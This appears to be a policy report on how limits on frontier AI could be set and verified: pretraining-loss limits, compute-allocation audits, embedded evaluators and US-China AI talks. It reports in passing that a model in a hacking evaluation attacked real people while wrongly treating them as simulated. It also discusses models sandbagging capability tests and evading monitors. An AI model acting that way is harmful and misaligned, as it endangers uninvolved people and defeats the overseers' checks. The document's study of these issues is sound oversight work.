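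Bad results are informative even if the model suspects a test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers recreated the situation, the model often assumed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

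Capability tests could also catch a violation but could not certify that a model is safely below an agreed limit. If inspectors watch a model complete a forbidden task without cheating, they know it can do the task, regardless of its training or its reasoning about the test. If it fails, they have only a lower bound on its ability, which rises as testers try harder. Inspectors would also have to repeat the tests after each significant modification, and they could test only the models they knew about.

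## The proposal to limit AI by pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit their models partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Compute thresholds depend on the computation a developer puts into a model, and capability tests on what the finished model can do. Developers measure pretraining loss in between, before any post-training.

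### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does the same for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

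loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

Suppose a model has to predict three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 90%, 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.51.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The first model has a perplexity of 2.15 and the second has one of 1.67. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

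A model that predicts text well is also a good compressor, because a computer can store the text in less space by giving shorter codes to the tokens the model rates as more likely. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" it. If he is right, progress in compression is the main thing to monitor.

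### A limit that better algorithms do not erode

If algorithms improve sixfold in a year, a developer can reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute. Under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer could train a much better model with the same compute as before and still comply. A loss limit of 0.70 would stop training at the same point whatever method the developer used. Nobody would have to agree on how fast algorithms improve or lower the limit every year. This advantage matters now that Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

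Even with a loss limit, violators would become harder to find as algorithms improve, because developers could cross the limit with fewer chips. Inspectors can measure the loss only of models they know about, so they would still need to watch chips, and they would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of them.

Zach Stein-Perlman raised a related worry in a LessWrong comment on the proposal. Companies that stopped at the limit could keep improving their methods, and if China stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. He would rather cap compute or require a delay before companies use new models.

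### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which the company released in 2022. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested, and the main methods of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable.

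He wants the leading companies to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and could then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

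The window is below the loss of older models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, has a loss of about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. A model with that loss gives the right token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric mean), compared with 50% at a loss of 0.69, in the middle of the window.

Nothing special is known to happen at 50%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Nuclear inspectors' threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is based on the amount needed for a bomb, while Pachocki's window is based on the shape of a curve. The window may be a sensible place to pause, but a model could be dangerous at 0.71 or still harmless at 0.67.

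The condition for resuming is vaguer than the limit, because inspectors can calculate a loss, but someone has to judge whether a new monitoring method is good enough. If the companies judge the methods themselves, they will lose money until they approve one. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

### How soon models could reach the limit

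METR's researchers analysed OpenAI's data two days after Pachocki published it. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the points, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

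| Fall in loss | Time at 0.022 a year | Time at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window | 11 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.05 | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 0.10 | 4.5 years | 8 months |
| 0.204, from GPT-4o to the top of the window | 9.3 years | 16 months |

At the old rate, negotiators would have had years to agree on a limit, but at the new rate they might have only months. Adding the Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules took 600 days. In that time, the loss would fall by 0.26 at the new rate, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o's loss and the window.

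The new rate is uncertain because it rests on less than a year of data. METR later put it at four to ten times the old rate, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). If the old rate was 0.022 a year, a fall of 0.10 at the new rate would take between five and fourteen months.

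The acceleration may also be temporary. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the product of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and used computing power it already had. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

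The older data fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Anthropic's loss kept falling during that period, and its acceleration in 2026 is less clear. We would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not, but two companies are too few to confirm the explanation.

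Some of the bend could come from how the loss was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it did not correct for this, the losses before and after the change are not strictly comparable. But the change happened in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a bend in 2026.

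Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. This difference matters for a treaty because inspectors have a fair chance of noticing a bigger run but no easy way to detect a better method.

Two indices that combine the results of many capability tests, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, do not show a matching acceleration in 2026. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a research note that got less review than METR's reports do. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and more through pretraining since then, which would explain why overall capability rose without a visible break. If so,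 a limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and he cites OpenAI's models as evidence. The table shows the loss oaoage reports for each model alongside its score on Anthropic's capability index.

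| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Outsiders cannot fully check these scores. Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by Epoch AI, but according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about that group, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The main point does not depend on Anthropic's index, however, because o1 also did far better than GPT-4o on public science and mathematics tests.

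Inspectors who knew only a model's pretraining loss could not tell how much of its intelligence a developer had drawn out with reinforcement learning. This would be true even if reinforcement learning only draws out intelligence that pretraining put there, as Pachocki could answer. Reinforcement learning made o1 a bigger improvement on GPT-4o than GPT-4.5 was, although GPT-4.5 had a much better loss.

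Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the limit by changing how they organise the training or format the test, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. For instance, a developer could train a model to reserve 4% of its probability for a meaningless token that never occurs. The probability of every real token would fall by 4%, which would raise the loss by 0.04, but the model would still rank the real tokens in the same order. At the 2026 rate, this would hide about three months of progress.

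An inspector who could see all the probabilities would notice that trick at once, but would find it harder to object if the developer moved some of its training data from pretraining to a later stage. The raw model would then predict that kind of text less well, and the later training could make up the difference. The developer decides where pretraining ends, so a treaty would need to define that point itself.

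In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) agrees that someone could easily sabotage the loss on a particular text, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. That may be true of capability tests, because a model that recognises one can fail it on purpose, whereas a raw model predicting the next token has no task to refuse. The model is therefore less likely to cheat on a loss measurement, though the developer still could.

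Kaplan's remaining objection is that if the limit restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news article.

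This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone. It is weaker against what Pachocki proposed, because he wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two men seem to disagree less about whether to use loss than about how much weight it should have. Kaplan would also track:

- the overall capability of the model after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

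He suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under that proposal, for a period after finishing a new model, a company would not develop stronger AI using internal models capable of advancing the frontier.

Kaplan's measures are closer to what people are worried about, but they are harder to turn into a limit. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that a model cannot evade monitoring, since a model that evaded it successfully would look the same as one that hadn't tried. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a way to estimate AI's contribution to research, but the estimate requires detailed knowledge of a company's work.

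Combining several tests into one index does not solve this, because the result depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but no acceleration on an index built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a capability limit simply because they had chosen different tests.

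### The same model with different tokens

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their losses hard to compare. One company may treat a long word as a single token, while another splits it into three. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have a lower loss per token and would look closer to a common limit than they are.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 910 for each. One company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700:

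910 ÷ 1,300 = 0.70

910 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.54.

With a limit of 0.70 per token, the first company would be exactly at the limit and the second far beyond it. To meet it, the second company would have to use a much worse predictor, with a total of 1,190.

Inspectors can easily correct the calculation by dividing by something both companies count in the same way, such as characters. If the passage has 5,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.182 per character. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allowed for the adjustment but complained that people making a good-faith proposal should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

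The companies' use of different test texts is harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company may represent a better or worse model than 0.80 at the other. Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Inspectors could use the slopes to see whether a company is speeding up, but not to enforce a common limit.

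### What an inspector would need

Inspectors would need a test text that belonged to neither side. A treaty between the United States and China would probably need passages in both English and Chinese, since a model trained mainly in one language would look weaker in the other. The text would also have to stay secret, because a cheater could train its model to predict a leaked text badly and so make the model look weaker than it was. If the text got into an honest developer's training data by accident, its model would look stronger than it was.

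If the text leaked, inspectors would have to replace it, and the same limit could be slightly stricter or looser on the new text. They could adjust the limit by measuring an old public model's loss on both texts. The adjustment would be approximate, because the difference in loss might vary between models. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, an error of 0.02 would equal about seven weeks of progress.

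Inspectors would also need the raw model, as it was before post-training. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities a model assigns, so the finished product's loss is not a reliable substitute for the raw model's. A developer could hand over an older, weaker raw model and claim that its latest product was built from that one. To rule this out, inspectors could use the methods that Zhu and colleagues developed to compare the two models' weights. The developer would have to keep a copy of the raw model.

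The test would take little computation. Running the largest Llama 3.1 model on a text of a million tokens would require about 8 × 10^17 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. Sixteen H100 chips could do this in roughly two minutes. The inspectors would not need to see the company's training data, its customers' messages or its methods.

But the loss is sensitive information. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A government could use such figures to learn how far ahead or behind a rival was, and how quickly the gap was closing. Inspectors could protect this information by reporting only whether the loss was above or below the limit. Cankaya's proposed sealed computers, if anyone builds them, could run the test inside the owner's building and release only that answer.

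A company can show a trusted outsider more than a state would show a rival, but it will still withhold a lot. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A month later, Kaplan voluntarily published the company's loss curve, which suggests that companies may be more willing to share a model's loss than the methods used to achieve it.

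A state might therefore accept a sealed test that gave only a yes or no answer about its commercial models. It would have more reason to refuse a test of a secret military model, because agreeing would mean admitting that the model existed.

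## Auditing what AI companies use their computing power for

Limits on training compute and on pretraining loss apply to one model at a time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a company-wide limit, under which each AI company could use only a small share of its compute to make models more capable. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute among uses such as research and serving customers, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the proposal on its blog in November 2026.

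Dean and Larsen are trying to give a concrete meaning to "pacing", the word that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others use for deliberately slowing AI development. Leicht complained that same week in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means", and warned that policymakers might otherwise settle for a flawed version.

A limit on how a company uses its compute also covers its experiments to find better methods. Those methods erode a training-compute threshold. Outsiders can probably check compute more easily than most other aspects of AI research. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs", according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). A United Nations brief (2025) lists compute allocation among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon.

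### From logs to a published split

The proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every workload and the chip-hours it used. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code and data, and any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange will feed into training. It keeps a transcript unless it has promised the customer not to.
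2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI software and staff then sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. A random draw picks them, with larger projects more likely to come up.
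4. An independent auditor verifies the published figures.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two example splits, which are not any real company's figures.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer exchanges that later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
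| Other research, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the limit, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and the company can keep earning money from it if customers want to buy that much more. This would make the plan easier for companies to accept than MIRI's draft treaty, under which owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

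### How much a cap would slow progress

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

A simple model gives a sense of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

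(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stayed the same and the capabilities share fell from 66% to 15%, progress would run at about 51% of its previous speed, or (15 ÷ 66)^0.45. Progress could slow further because AI agents now do part of the labour, and the compute they run on counts towards the cap.

But the cap limits only a share of a company's compute, so the amount it allows grows with the total. If a company tripled its compute, 15% of the new total would equal 45% of the old one. Regulators would not have to revise the cap whenever algorithms improved, as they would with a training-compute threshold, but they would have to either revise it as companies bought more chips or limit total compute as well.

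### What an audit could miss

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their method could withstand pressure from companies that wanted to cheat. A company might leave out some of the compute it uses, or label capabilities work as something else. Mislabeling can happen without deliberate deception, because teams have a reason to describe their work in whatever way gets them more compute. Dean and Larsen think that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure.

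Whether that is good enough depends on the agreement. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. In Greenblatt's model, its progress would be about 16% faster (1.4^0.45 ≈ 1.16), which other companies could probably tolerate during a slowdown. But if the company had a million H100s, the hidden 6% would be 60,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they could perform 10^26 operations in 48 days, so the audit would be much too loose to enforce a ban on large training runs.

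The random sample of projects helps more than its size suggests. If 5% of the compute in the sampled categories really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one example about 79% of the time, and two consecutive reports would include at least one between them about 95% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures in places where misreporting has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a law with serious penalties. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because a chief executive and board who could be liable for false figures would want to be sure the figures were correct.

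### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count any compute used for work that improves AI capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. Their definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI models to help with any of these. They admit that the definition is imprecise and has many edge cases.

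In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two requirements for a definition. Cutting the compute used for the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even after companies rearrange or relabel their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on which activities it covers, even if they disagree about how useful each one is.

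Counting everything an AI company does would meet all these conditions. Westover and Sheffield still exempt some work because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if auditors found it too hard to tell exempt work from the rest.

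They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. This makes sense because a company would complain if its safety project were counted as capabilities work, and the auditor could look again. If capabilities work were wrongly exempted, the company would keep quiet and might move more work into the exempt category. The drawback is that wrongly counted safety projects would compete with capabilities research for the same 15%, and a company short of compute might cut the safety projects first.

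Some borderline cases are easy to classify under these rules. Suppose a company answers a customer's question and later trains a model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen count the computation used to answer the question towards capabilities, even if the company paraphrases the exchange before training on it. An auditor can classify such cases from the log, provided the log accurately records what is used in training.

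An AI coding agent is harder to classify if it spends the morning on software for detecting misuse and the afternoon on code for a training run. The agent and the chips are the same for both tasks, so the auditor has to look at what the work led to. The logs would link the agent to the research jobs it launched, which might let the auditor classify the morning's and afternoon's work separately. If both projects used the same code from the agent, an auditor who preferred false positives would count the work on that code as capabilities research.

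The rules work worst for research that makes a model follow its safety instructions more reliably. The same research may make the model better at following customers' instructions, and so more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, it would count as capabilities work. Much alignment research has both effects, so a strict auditor might exempt little safety research.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which would save auditors a lot of work. But a small experiment can produce an important idea, so the rule depends on the assumption that a company needs far more compute to develop the idea into a better model. Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research gives this assumption some support.

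### Sorting by purpose or listing by item

The definition resembles the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, but it depends on effects instead of intentions. A training run that makes a model more capable counts towards the cap whatever the company's motives. The auditor therefore doesn't have to judge intentions, but still has to predict what a piece of research will lead to.

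Chemical inspectors rarely have to make that kind of judgement on a routine visit, because the schedules list the chemicals to look for. A compute auditor would have to make it for every large workload, perhaps every two weeks.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers list the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that exceeded a threshold would get incentives to move resources elsewhere, for instance to serving customers and developing new applications.

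Auditors could probably apply a list of specific activities faster than a broad definition, and with fewer arguments. But a list from early 2023 might well have omitted the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1, and companies invent methods much faster than governments have updated the chemical schedules. A sensible compromise would keep the broad definition and add a list of activities that always count, so that auditors could use their judgement only for the rest.

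Another alternative is for auditors to judge safety directly. A company would have to convince them that a model was safe to deploy, and halt development if it could not. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, after which companies would continue dangerously with a "stamp of approval", a phrase John Bolton also used against the biological weapons protocol. Auditing compute would also require difficult judgements, but auditors could start from chip-hours.

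### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocated its compute, how well it oversaw its AI agents, and how much of its AI research was done by AI. It expected the figures to change if companies coordinated a slowdown. Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). "Leading" meant making consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, though people still supervised the work.

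Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Dean and Larsen would also have AI do some of the sorting, which leaves open whose AI to use. An auditor can check a sample of the ratings by hand, but a rival would hardly trust the other side's model to rate the rest.

Outsiders have also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising an internal survey on how staff used the model.

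According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

The next report showed why access to the private version matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

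The public wording was arguably accurate, so an auditor who checked only whether each published statement was true might have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after that review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models.

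### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had much closer access for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, also published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

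METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's capability index, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so even evaluators with this much access could not rule out a small speed-up.

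They also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli counts the effect of that compute separately from AI's share. The disagreement matters for Dean and Larsen's plan because a cap on research compute would slow progress more if compute explains more of the acceleration.

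Outsiders can examine Tadepalli's equation but not most of METR's key evidence, which Anthropic redacted under its right to remove any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

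This rule is useful because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has since formalised this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

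OpenAI named four embedded evaluators in mid-November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. METR now works inside two competing companies. It may be able to compare them by a common standard, but each company has to trust it not to reveal secrets to the other.

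Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no legal powers and depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Amodei wants to change this through American legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five elements he thinks it should contain, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

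### If the inspected party were a rival state

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from a domestic slowdown to an international one as early as feasible. If companies had kept logs in a standard form during the domestic slowdown, and auditors had already argued over the difficult categories, negotiators would have tested methods to work from.

The redaction arrangement would be much less useful for verifying a treaty. Anthropic showed METR its evidence but kept it from the public, including its competitors. If a rival government's inspectors had seen the same evidence, redacting their report would not keep it from that government. The company would have to withhold the evidence from the inspectors, as the managed-access rules in the biological weapons talks would have allowed. Judging by METR's experience, the inspectors would then lose most of the informative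 evidence.

Having an international agency carry out the inspections, as the nuclear and chemical treaties do, would reduce the problem. But its inspectors would come from member states, and one of them may be able to memorize a method for training models more efficiently, which would be much more valuable than the layout of a reactor.

Legal penalties would also be much less effective under a treaty. Dean and Larsen worry about deception by executives and about conspiracies that a company's leaders don't know about. Courts, regulators and nervous board members can reduce both risks. But a government that has signed a treaty might order the deception itself, and it would have power over the courts and regulators meant to punish it.

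Military work would also be hard to audit. Dean and Larsen already need a separate way to classify the compute of customers whose exchanges the company has promised not to keep. A defence ministry would want to reveal even less, and it might use a lot of compute. If inspectors were not allowed to classify that compute, they could count it all as capabilities work, in keeping with the preference for false positives. The ministry's work would then use up the country's allowance, so the government would have a strong reason to reject the rule.

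Rival states would therefore probably have to settle for a cruder distinction between training models and running finished ones, which they might one day check with hardware on the chips or network. This would reveal far less about a country's research than project descriptions and interviews would. But an AI agent that designs experiments for the next model is itself a finished model, so the compute used to run it would be permitted. If Anthropic's estimate is right, that kind of research grew from under 1% to 26% of the company's total in six months.

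## What the United States and China have discussed, and what could be checked

In 2026 the United States and China agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also described spoken understandings that went further. Neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its AI, and none of this limits what either may build.

### The record from May to November

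Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which the governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade.

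The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, but their wording differs. The White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American version.

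On October 23, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said he wanted the United States and China to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" and to make AI serve "common prosperity", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent described a narrower agenda on November 10. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

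On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a broader disagreement, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under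 human control".

On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. By November 28 neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### What would count as a breach

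| Item | Where it appears | What would show a breach | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round of talks in November | Both governments' written statements | The officials did not meet | Anyone, if the governments announce their meetings |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements | The channel does not exist or nobody answers | Either government |
| AI under human control | Chinese written statements | A system that its operators could not stop | Mainly the operators |
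| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | An attack that software launched by itself | Mainly the attacking force |
| Minimum guardrails | A news report on the Shenzhen meeting | Nothing, until someone defines the guardrails | Nobody yet |

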